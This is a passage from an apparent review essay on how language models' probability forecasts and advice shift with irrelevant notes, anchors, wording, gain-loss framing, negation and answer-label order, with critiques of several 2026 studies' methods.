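| Fear | The requester is scared about what the stock might do next | Perhaps, of larger price moves |
| Optimism | "I'm feeling really optimistic about this." | Perhaps, of a rise |
| Uninformed guess | The requester knows little about forecasting but has a gut feeling of around 70% | Perhaps, but very weak |

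The uninformed guess and the optimistic note increased incoherence the most, and the worst notes raised it by an order of magnitude. From a baseline of 0.002, a tenfold increase would mean that at least one of the 14 answers was wrong by about two percentage points. The coffee, battery, fear and investment notes also produced statistically significant increases. Andrews and Sarkar don't list the gambling note as significant.

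Even a relevant note should not make the answers incoherent. If the requester's optimism is evidence that the stock will rise, the model should raise its probability of a rise and lower its probability of a fall by the same amount, so that the two still sum to one. The test therefore works even when people disagree about whether a note is relevant.

The exception is the note with the uninformed guess, which accompanied all 14 questions. "The probability" in that note refers to whichever event the question is about, so the requester's gut feeling was 70% for an event in one session and 70% for the opposite event in another. A model that gave the guess a little weight might be acting reasonably in every session, and the contradictions would come from the notes. The optimistic note may have a similar problem, since a model could take "this" to mean the event in the question and not the stock.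 Neither explanation applies to the notes about a phone battery or a cup of coffee.

Even a small weight on the number in the note can make the answers incoherent. Suppose the right probabilities for an event and its complement are 0.40 and 0.60, and the model moves each answer a tenth of the way toward the note's 0.70. The answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which sum to 1.04, and the guaranteed profit is 0.02. If the number in the note were 50%, the answers would move to 0.41 and 0.59. These still sum to one, so a negation check would not detect the pull. Checking the four separate ranges would detect it, because their probabilities would sum to 1.10.

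Forecasts can stay perfectly coherent while an irrelevant note changes them. If mentioning coffee raised the probability of a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowered the probability of a fall from 0.50 to 0.40, the two would still sum to 1, and no set of bets could guarantee a profit against them. The forecasts themselves are therefore worth comparing with and without the note, as well as their coherence. The coffee note could also serve as a control for the battery note, since it made answers less coherent without mentioning a number.

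*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used a control of this kind when adding misleading news articles to a forecasting prompt. It measured the effect of adding five balanced articles to each question and subtracted that from the effect of the misleading ones. Even with no added articles, two runs of the forecaster with Qwen2.5-7B differed in probability by 0.06 on average and disagreed on the predicted outcome 12% of the time.

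More capable models may be better at ignoring irrelevant facts, at least in logic problems. In *DERELAB* (2026), models received new facts one at a time and had to decide whether a conclusion still followed. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of the irrelevant facts, compared with less than 1% for GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B. This may not carry over to forecasts, which usually lack the kind of definite answer that lets a strong model disregard irrelevant facts in a logic problem.

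### When a number pulls the estimate

The phone battery is an example of an anchor, a number that draws an estimate toward itself. Researchers often measure the pull by giving a model a high anchor in one prompt and a low anchor in another. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used factual quantities and set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. The anchoring index is

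[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

The anchoring index is 0 if the anchors have no effect on the model's answers and 1 if the answers equal the anchors. For a true value of 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67. A model that answers 110 with the high anchor and 90 with the low one has an index of about 0.25.

Jhang presented the same numbers either as the output of an unrelated random generator or as figures from a reliable source. For random numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average anchoring indices, and GPT-OSS-120B's was 0.04. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had an index of about 0.95, which means it came close to repeating the anchor. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's to 0.20, so this method does not reliably reduce anchoring.

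Random numbers barely affected GPT-OSS-120B's answers to Jhang's factual questions, but mentioning a phone battery changed its stock forecasts. The model's prior knowledge probably explains much of the difference. When *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the same model, the median anchoring index was 0.00 for general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities.

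Repeating the anchor may be rational when a quantity is invented, because the anchor may be the only information the model has. The study had not yet tested cases where a model knows something but not the answer, which include most forecasts. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises related work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that a model's confidence affected its response to an anchor more than its correctness did. Models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, and follow one when they were right but unsure.

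In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models management scenarios with and without an irrelevant number, and the models answered by choosing a point on a scale. All seven models' answers shifted toward the number, by an average of 16% of the scale's length, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift, but the study tested only a limited range of reasoning lengths. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most about 800 reasoning tokens in any condition, even when it was allowed 8,192.

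Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced the shift in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 1.5% of the scale on average, and with five scenarios the result could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing irrelevant numbers is a safer solution for anyone who controls the prompt.

### Does a probability belong to an event or to its description?

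A bet pays out on what happens, whatever words describe it. If a model's probability depends on the description, two tickets on the same event will have different prices, and buying the cheap one while selling the dear one gives a sure profit. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with ten pairs of equivalent questions, together with ten negated pairs and ten series of nested events. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B each question in a separate chat. Gemini's answers included these:

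| Relation | First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same event | At least 1,000 deaths in direct India–Pakistan conflict before 2027? | 3% | Death toll in that conflict reaches four figures before 2027? | 10% |
| Second event implies the first | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? | 60% | Russia controls at least 75% of it? | 80% |
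| Opposite events | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | China does not? | 88% |

For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the cases contained a contradiction. That figure probably overstates the effect of wording. Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest difference as a violation, and sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7 without measuring the noise floor. Each nested series had six thresholds, which make 15 pairs, and failed if any one pair was in the wrong order. Random variation is a less convincing explanation for 3% against 10%, or for probabilities of two opposite events that sum to 123%.

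One of the equivalent pairs isn't quite equivalent. The first question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the second is whether they will "strike down" those restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so blocking should be at least as likely. Qwen's answers of 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down may therefore be sensible. Gemini gave 30% and 35%, and Gemma gave 60% and 70%, which is inconsistent whether or not the two questions are treated as equivalent.

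### Asking related questions together

When Filbry and colleagues asked the related questions one after another in a single chat, contradictions fell to 10% of cases for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma. Andrews and Sarkar found an even larger improvement when GPT-OSS-120B estimated all 14 probabilities in one reply. The guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, and the remainder was about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing events with no such simple relation made the answers less coherent, so the benefit doesn't come just from asking for several numbers at once.

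This shows that the models can apply the rules of probability when they see which events are related. Filbry and colleagues attribute the contradictions between chats to the lack of a shared record, not to ignorance of the rules. Averaging repeated answers doesn't supply that record, which helps explain why averaging did so little for GPT-OSS-120B.

Jhang found a smaller effect in current models. In one test, models read about a man who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide. They then estimated the probability that he drove a long-haul truck, and the probability that he both drove one and belonged to a birdwatching club. The second probability can't exceed the first. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the two estimates in separate sessions instead of in one reply, the probability of the combination rose by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points relative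 to that of the single event. These are average differences, so they don't show how often a model rated the combination as more likely.

Someone who needs a consistent set of forecasts should ask for them together. But their coherence is then weak evidence that they are accurate. A model that has just given an event a probability of 0.35 can subtract to get 0.65 for the negated question, even if it would have answered that question with 0.12 in a fresh chat. The 0.35 may still be badly wrong, and the second answer gives no sign of the error. In a robustness test, each question therefore needs its own session.

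### Coherent forecasters and accurate ones

Across the 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar's study, the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Profits varied by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had clearly different profits, but only 32 had clearly different Brier scores.

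Coherence is therefore a sensitive way to tell models apart, but the choice of subject may have strengthened the correlation. The next day's return on an unnamed stock is nearly unpredictable, so a good forecast consists mostly of sensible base rates. A model whose probabilities don't add up must have some of those base rates wrong. On political or scientific questions, one model may know more than another, and coherence can't measure that. Some models also had training data from after the dates in the sample, which could have improved their accuracy scores. Memorised outcomes could affect the profits too, but the profits would still correctly measure the contradictions in the answers.

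Paleka and colleagues found weaker and less regular relations between coherence and accuracy. With all ten rules combined, the correlation between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score was 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for those from news articles. With the frequentist metric, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional rules were the most closely related to accuracy, and several others had almost no relation to it. There were only about 14 forecasters, many of them the same model with a different prompt, so a correlation below roughly 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The correlation of 0.92 for the conditional rule is the highest of 40, so it is probably an overestimate.

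Better models may be better at both forecasting and staying coherent. To check this, Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU. The correlations were 0.55 for site questions and 0.38 for news questions, lower than the correlations between Brier scores and the combined coherence measures. Coherence may therefore carry some information about forecasting skill beyond general ability, though the sample is too small to be confident of this.

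A coherent forecast can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, however wrong they are.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing contradictions would improve accuracy. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini a question and either its negation or a paraphrase, then replaced the original answer with the one given by the arbitrage calculation. Repeating the procedure on its own output made the forecasts steadily more consistent on the rules it used, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules. This doesn't contradict the guaranteed improvement in the example of 0.70 and 0.40, which applies to the combined score of both answers, not to the score of the original answer alone.

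## Experiments with equivalent framings

Coherence checks compare a model's answers about related events, while framing experiments present the same facts in different ways. Researchers use "framing" for several kinds of edit, and the correct response depends on the kind of edit.

| Edit | Example | What an ideal reasoner does |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary probability | "A 60% chance of success" becomes "a 40% chance of failure" | Gives the same advice, unless the choice of words reveals something relevant |
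| Negated question | "Should they do it?" becomes "Should they not do it?" | Changes the reply so that the position stays the same, but may answer "no" to both if the act is optional |
| Suggested answer | "What kind of legal problem is this?" becomes "Is this a consumer problem?" | Reaches the same verdict on the facts, unless the suggestion is itself evidence |

### Advice about a 60% chance and a 40% chance

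In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) put complementary probabilities into requests for advice. In one scenario, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version mentions a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version mentions a 40% chance that it will not. Both end with "What should I do?" A neutral version gives the 60% as an estimated probability. The benchmark has 240 scenarios, 60 in each of four areas: healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each scenario is presented with four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three wordings, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

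Seven models answered each prompt in a separate conversation. They had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk of the action from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues grouped the replies by model, scenario and probability, then compared them within each group. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups, or 32.4%. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 groups, or 0.63%. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63.3% of groups, and the other six models ranged from 21.6% (Qwen3-VL-235B) to 33.4% (GPT-5).

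Loss wording raised the average risk rating for all seven models, by 0.285 points overall. The difference was largest when the chance of success was low (0.535 points at 20%, against 0.109 at 80%). Three people who didn't know which wording a model had seen also rated 140 pairs of replies. They thought the replies to loss wording made the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24).

### Why the changes ran through "uncertain"

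In 2,111 of the 2,153 changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". A simple threshold model shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model scores each action from −1 to 1 and answers "yes" above 0.3, "no" below −0.3 and "uncertain" otherwise. If loss wording lowers every score by 0.2, a score of 0.4 drops to 0.2 and "yes" becomes "uncertain", while a score of −0.2 drops to −0.4 and "uncertain" becomes "no". A drop of 0.2 can't turn "yes" into "no", because the score would have to fall by more than 0.6, the width of the "uncertain" band.

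The middle band was probably wide because the prompts gave little detail. The startup user doesn't say how much the investment might return or what the savings are for, so "uncertain" is often a sensible answer. The low rate of direct reversals therefore depends partly on the answer format. If the model had to choose between "yes" and "no", with one threshold at zero, the same drop of 0.2 would reverse its advice for every score between 0 and 0.2.

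Loss wording also biased the advice against acting. In 1,301 groups, "uncertain" under gain wording became "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 "yes" became "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of all changes. Loss wording also made some of the advice firmer, since "no" is more definite than "uncertain". The human raters judged the replies to loss wording more directive (3.55 against 3.23).

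### Comparing frames with exact repeats

Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test to measure how often replies differ even when the wording stays the same. Three models answered questions about 32 scenarios at all four probabilities, three times for each wording, with the prompts rewritten in a conversational style. Two replies disagreed 7.1% of the time when they answered the same wording, and 34.3% of the time when one answered the gain wording and the other the loss wording.

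The experiment had no paraphrase control, so some of this gap could reflect ordinary sensitivity to wording. But such sensitivity should push answers in both directions, so it is a poor explanation for changes that went the same way 92% of the time.

The conversational rewrite barely affected the overall result. Recommendations differed between matched gain and loss replies 36.8% of the time with the original templates and 34.2% with the conversational prompts. Rates for individual models changed more. In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (32.6% against 22.8%), but with conversational prompts the rates were 14.1% for Gemini and 32.0% for Claude. The conversational test also used fewer scenarios, which may explain part of the reversal. Neither ranking is good evidence of which model is more robust.

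### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tried two fixes on the same three models. The first rewrites the user's statement in a standard form that gives both probabilities, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome. The second leaves the statement unchanged and tells the model to work out the complementary probability and ignore whether the wording is positive or negative.

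| Prompt | Recommendation changed between frames | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational, no repair | 34.2% | 0.363 |
| Instruction to ignore the wording | 22.8% | 0.154 |
| Both probabilities in standard form | 6.7% | −0.010 |

The standard form was almost certain to work because it turns the gain and loss statements into the same sentence, so the model receives identical prompts. The remaining 6.7% is about what repeating the same prompt produces. This confirms that the probability statement caused the differences, but it doesn't show that the models became better at recognising equivalent statements. The instruction is a better test of that ability, and it removed only a third of the changes.

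The standard form is still the better choice for an advice tool, with two cautions. It always mentions success first, and mentioning failure first might produce different advice. If so, the advice would be biased the same way for every user, and comparing gain and loss prompts could not reveal it. The software also has to state the complement correctly. For a 60% chance of recovery, that is a 40% chance of no recovery, not a 40% chance of death.

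### Sure things and gambles

Classic framing experiments, such as Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, offer a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested models on four such problems. In one, a storm threatens 600 pieces of municipal equipment. The certain option loses 400, and the gamble has a one-in-three chance of losing none and a two-in-three chance of losing all 600. Each problem also had a mirrored version, so every topic appeared with both gain and loss wording.

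All six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording. In some runs, the models could read up to two, three or four of seven cards before choosing, which gave information about the options such as cost, timing and reliability. The table gives the drop in safe choices in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
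| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Most of the details the cards added counted against the gamble. That would push models toward the safe option under loss wording even if they were as sensitive to the frame as before. Under gain wording they already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time, so that rate had little room to rise. The prompt format also changed between the runs without cards and the runs with them. The results therefore don't establish that more information makes most models less sensitive to framing.

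Without cards, paraphrases that kept the frame also changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A framing effect measured with one vignette in one wording is therefore a rough estimate at best.

All six models answered without reasoning. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models on choices between gambles and found that gain or loss framing had little effect on reasoning models and a large effect on conversational ones. However, they count a model as consistent if its choice reverses between the two versions. This suggests that their loss version replaces a chance of winning $100 with a chance of losing $100, which is a different problem. A model that always picks the higher expected payoff will reverse its choice, but someone who dislikes risk could reasonably pick the safer option both times.

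Reasoning doesn't seem to remove framing effects in general. Ge and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reasoning model, yet it changed its advice in about a third of the groups in the main gain-loss benchmark. A likely explanation is that a model can calculate the expected payoff of a gamble with stated prizes, but the advice questions don't contain enough information to do this.

### Questions that suggest an answer

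In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) studied questions that name a possible answer or supply a reason for one. They built 54,756 questions from 756 situations in law, finance, medicine and household robotics, and experts set the correct answers. In one legal example, someone wants to sue a large chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which office to name in the claim. The correct category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". A question can name either category and can also open with a leading premise, such as the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed.

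Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered the text questions without reasoning first. On multiple-choice items, they were right 55% to 62% of the time when the question was neutral, 70% to 90% when it suggested the correct answer and 48% to 62% when it suggested a wrong one. Some models followed suggestions much more than others. Mistral 7B was right 87.9% of the time when the question simply named the correct option and 27.5% when it named a wrong one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 67.3% and 61.0%.

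Kim and colleagues conclude that naming an answer in the question has much more effect than attaching a misleading reason. When they attached a reason for a wrong answer to a supposedly neutral question, Mistral 7B was right 85.2% of the time. But each of the nine models scored higher on these questions than the best model did on neutral ones, and it is strange for a misleading reason to raise accuracy. Their template for these questions is "Is this A based on ⟨B⟩?", where A is the correct answer and ⟨B⟩ is a reason for a wrong one. If the multiple-choice items followed that template, the questions named the correct answer, so the experiment can't show that misleading reasons are harmless.

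They also counted how often a model answered every version of a situation's questions correctly. Multiple-choice situations had about 33 versions each. Phi-4 did best, with a perfect score on 35.2% of situations, and averaged about 38% on the rest. Gemma 3 4B did worst, with a perfect score on 1.4%. On yes-or-no items, which had more than 54 versions per situation, no model had a perfect score on any situation.

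The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice result because half of the yes-or-no questions contain a negation, as in "This is not a courts question, correct?", and the multiple-choice items contain none. When the situation does belong under "courts", the answer key requires "No". But a reply of "No" could mean either that the statement is wrong or that this isn't a courts question, and "Yes" could be just as ambiguous. A few such items are enough to rule out a perfect score.

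Some of the robot instructions were given a mismatched purpose, which changes their meaning. One version tells the robot to put a candle and other objects on a table "for clearing the table", which contradicts itself. The robot completed 53% of the task when the purpose was mismatched, compared with 58% when it fit.

### "Should" and "should not"

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) audited how 23 models handle negation, using 14 ethical dilemmas in seven areas, including medicine, finance and war. In one, a repairman's daughter needs surgery that the family can't afford, and the repairman could rob a store to pay for it. For each dilemma, Elkins and Chun gave every model four proposals to agree or disagree with, and repeated each proposal 30 times.

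The audit converts every reply into a position on the act. Agreeing with "They should rob the store" and disagreeing with "They should not rob the store" both count as endorsing the robbery. The fragility index for each model and dilemma is the highest endorsement rate among the four proposals minus the lowest. It is 0 if the position never changes and 1 at most. The mean index was 0.52. Sampling noise alone can't explain this, because with 30 replies per proposal, a model that endorsed the act half the time under every proposal would have an index of about 0.19.

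Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00 and OLMo-3 7B scored 1.00. Switching on reasoning reduced Grok 4.1's index from 0.48 to 0.23 but helped other model families less. Small open models averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for both US and Chinese commercial models. Elkins and Chun attribute this gap to investment in alignment, although the open models were also much smaller than most of the commercial ones.

They suggest that weak models react to a phrase like "rob the store" and miss the "not" in front of it. Converting their endorsement rates back into replies reveals another possible explanation. This table gives the share of replies that disagreed with each type of proposal, averaged over all the dilemmas, and uses the robbery to illustrate each type.

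| Proposal | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store | 69% | 75% | 71% |
| They should not rob the store | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| They should save their daughter even if it means robbing the store | 66% | 66% | 54% |
| They should not save their daughter if it means robbing the store | 49% | 61% | 97% |

The small open models disagreed with most proposals of every type. They rejected "should" proposals 71% of the time and "should not" proposals 80% of the time, so they must have rejected both versions in at least 51% of pairs. A model that ignored the word "not" would produce this pattern, but so would a model that tends to disagree with any proposal. An experiment would need to balance wording, order and verdict to distinguish between these explanations.

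Rejecting both proposals isn't always a contradiction either. Someone who considers an act permissible but optional will disagree both that people should do it and that they should not. The audit counts the second reply as an endorsement, so this stable view gets an index of 1, the worst possible score. Few people would view robbery this way, but the view is common for some other choices, such as publishing a result early. The proposals about the daughter are even less equivalent. A model might reject "They should not save their daughter" because it hopes for some other way to save her. The audit shows that many models give different answers to these four proposals, but the index overstates how often they contradict themselves.

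### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A listener may learn something from which of two logically equivalent statements a speaker chooses. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames *information equivalent* only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. They argue that reacting differently to two frames is irrational only if the frames are information equivalent.

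In an example from Sher and McKenzie's overview *Framing Effects*, people are more likely to mention a research team's success rate if the team is generally impressive than if it is generally poor, even when the record is the same. Suppose, for illustration, that managers quote the success rate for 80% of good teams and 50% of poor ones, and otherwise quote the failure rate. If half of all teams are good, a team whose manager quotes the success rate is good with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62. If the manager quotes the failure rate, the probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29. A funder can therefore reasonably give more money to the team whose success rate was quoted, even if the two records are identical.

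Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences can cause framing effects in people. Students rated a basketball player 4.93 out of 10 on average if they read that he made 40% of his shots, and 3.42 if they read that he missed 60%. Other students read the same descriptions but estimated a typical player's record. Those who read "made" guessed on average that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%. The researchers then gave each guess to a new student, along with a description of the player that stated both percentages. These students all read the same wording, but their ratings averaged 5.50 when the guess came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 when it came from someone who had read "missed", so the inference alone reproduced roughly two-thirds of the original gap.

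People who already know the typical value have less to infer from the frame. In a second experiment, the predicted gap between frames was 2.27 points for people who knew least about basketball and 0.56 for those who knew most. Basketball knowledge made no difference to the framing effect in a medical example. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which treat boys as the standard. Readers who were better at detecting this kind of implication were more likely to judge the standard group to be more skilled.

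This is good evidence that some human framing effects come from sensible inference. The evidence is strongest when a single figure describes one thing, and Sher and McKenzie leave open whether it extends to gambles. Language models learn from human text and may have picked up the same regularities, but experiments on people can't establish that.

### When a shift is an error

The objection is partly valid for the gain-loss benchmark. The researchers' templates determined the wording of the prompts, but the models were given no information that would distinguish it from a user's own wording. A user who writes about a 40% chance of failure may be more worried than one who writes about a 60% chance of success. Worry is relevant to whether a person should risk their savings, so slightly more cautious advice for the first user could be reasonable.

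The objection doesn't apply to the probability itself. A model that accepts that the chance of success is 60% should use that number even if the user states it as a 40% chance of failure. The objection also fails when a form or a program determines the wording. Suppose one hospital's software always reports survival rates and another's always reports death rates. The difference in wording is unrelated to the patients, so a model that recommends an operation at the first hospital and advises against it for an identical patient at the second is wrong at one of them.

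In the choices between sure things and gambles, some effects are so large that it is hard to think of anything the wording could reveal about a storm or a wildfire that would justify them. Without cards, Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option 84% of the time under gain wording and 5% under loss wording. The outbreak problem is less clear, because "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, while "400 people will die" states it. When Chandramouli and Gernand left out that topic, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with cards had gaps of at most 3 points between the two wordings.

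Following a suggested answer can be sensible even if it sometimes leads a model to the wrong one, because it improves overall accuracy when users name the right category often enough. Mistral 7B's accuracy is 87.9% with a correct suggestion, 27.5% with a wrong one, and between 55% and 62% with neutral wording, so it breaks even when somewhere between 46% and 57% of suggestions are right. A lawyer's suggestions would probably be right more often than that, but a confused customer's might not be. However, asking "Is this a consumer question?" only very weakly suggests that it is one, and the text already contains the relevant facts, so the model seems to defer far too much to wrong suggestions.

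Testers can also remove the model's reason to infer anything from the wording, either by telling it that a coin toss determined the wording or by supplying the typical value that an expert would know. If the answer still shifts, information in the speaker's choice of words can't explain it. Questions with a definite answer serve the same purpose, because nothing a model could infer about the speaker would change the correct answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) used simple numerical comparisons, where the correct answer is "more", "less" or "equal", and found that the wording still pushed models' errors in a particular direction.

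## Experiments that swap answer labels, order and polarity

Elkins and Chun's audit could not show why the small open models disagreed with most proposals, and every yes-or-no question has the same problem. If a model answers "no" to "Do you approve of this act?", any of four things could be responsible:

- It judges the act to be wrong.
- It tends to produce the word "no", whatever "no" means in context.
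- It tends to choose the option printed last, and the prompt ended with "Answer yes or no."
- It tends to give negative verdicts, whatever word or letter expresses them.

The last tendency, or its affirmative counterpart, is *verdict attachment* if it remains after an experiment has balanced word, order and label.

Even when a model is also asked the opposite question, a "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" could come from the word "no", its position among the answer options or the model's verdict. Huang separated these causes with a crossed design, in which every version of one factor appears equally often with every version of the others.

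### Separating the word from its position

The simplest crossing uses four prompts. Two ask "Do you APPROVE" of an act and two ask "Do you OPPOSE" it. In each pair, one prompt ends with "yes or no" and the other with "no or yes". As in Elkins and Chun's audit, "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second both count as endorsing the act. Suppose a model endorses the act at these rates:

| Question | "Yes" printed first | "No" printed first |
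|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Do you oppose? | 0.90 | 0.70 |

When "yes" comes first, the endorsement rate is 0.20 for the "approve" question and 0.90 for the other, a difference of −0.70. This difference is the word pull plus the position pull, because endorsing the act under "approve" means choosing both the word "yes" and the option printed first. An ordinary flipped-question test would give the combined −0.70 as the bias. When "no" comes first, the difference is 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, which is the word pull minus the position pull. Adding the two differences and halving the result gives a word pull of −0.50, toward "no". Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives a position pull of −0.20, toward the option printed last.

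The four rates average 0.55, so the answers slightly favour the act, even though the model outputs "yes" only a quarter of the time.

### Replacing yes and no with neutral labels

These four prompts can't separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming, because the two always go together. Huang therefore added prompts that end with "Answer ONLY with a single letter: 'A' for yes or 'B' for no." They vary three things: the verb, which letter means yes, and which option comes first. That makes eight prompts. This table gives made-up rates at which a model affirms, by whichever letter means yes:

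| Question | Meaning of A | Yes option first | No option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | Yes | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Do you approve? | No | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Do you oppose? | Yes | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Do you oppose? | No | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Because the two questions are opposites, the average over the eight prompts should be 0.50 regardless of how the model rates the act. Here the average is 0.70, which gives a verdict attachment of 2 × 0.70 − 1 = +0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1.

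The other three quantities are differences between halves of the same table. The model answers yes to 60% of the "approve" questions and 80% of the "oppose" questions, so its stance is −0.20, against the act. It answers yes 65% of the time when A means yes and 75% when B does, a pull of −0.10 toward the letter B. It answers yes 72% of the time when the yes option comes first and 68% when it comes second, a pull of +0.04 toward the first option. Each comparison balances the other factors, so none of these effects is confounded with another.

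### A pull toward a word and a pull toward affirming

Huang applied both designs to 20 moral dilemmas on subjects such as sacrificing one person for others, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each dilemma, the action with better overall consequences conflicts with a moral rule. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. The study made 1,353,104 calls, each in a fresh conversation at temperature 1.

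Five configurations show the range of results. Negative values mean a pull toward "no" in the word column and toward the option printed last in the position column.

| Model and reasoning setting | Ordinary flip test | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
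| Claude Sonnet 5, low | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to almost everything when "yes" came first. The word "no" and its position are more likely to explain this than a neutral stance. A model that neither approved nor opposed would also have rejected both questions when the answers were letters, which would give a large negative verdict attachment, but Sonnet 4.5's was close to zero. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because only 43% of the planned sets of yes-or-no replies were complete and readable, and the lettered test covers only 11 dilemmas.

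Luna looks almost unbiased in the yes-or-no test, where its word pull of −0.03 is well within the range expected from chance. But with letters, its averages imply that it affirmed approval 57% of the time and opposition 85% of the time, when the two should add up to 100%. The attachment also appeared with four other pairs of labels and at all three reasoning settings, with values from +0.16 to +0.42.

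In a balanced yes-or-no audit, "yes" always means affirming, so Luna's word score is its bias toward the word plus its bias toward affirming. The score would be zero if the two biases were equal and opposite, which may be why Luna passes. But when Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels, Luna still affirmed about two-thirds of the time, with almost no bias toward either word. Luna may instead have favoured affirming only when it had to translate its verdict into a code defined by the prompt. If so, the ordinary audit would be right about plain yes-or-no questions but a poor guide to coded ones.

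The attachment also depends on how the question expresses opposition. In a follow-up, instead of changing the verb, Huang wrote two complete questions, one about each course of action. Luna's verdict attachment with A and B fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is no longer clearly different from zero, and a pull of −0.29 toward "no" appeared in its place. For Sonnet 4.5, the pull toward "no" grew from −0.70 to −0.85. Luna's +0.42 therefore applies only to the approve-or-oppose version.

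Of the 23 model configurations, 20 had at least one bias of this kind that was larger than 0.05 and statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Newer models were not consistently less biased.

### Bias is largest when a model is nearly undecided

To find out when these biases affect an answer, Huang measured each model's stance without using yes-or-no answers. The models rated how acceptable each course of action was on numerical scales, in 24 versions with different wordings, ranges and directions. The stance θ is the rating of the course with better consequences minus the rating of its alternative, and runs from −1 to 1. It varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions, while the biases in binary answers reached 0.9.

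A logistic curve then links the stance to the two answers in a swapped pair:

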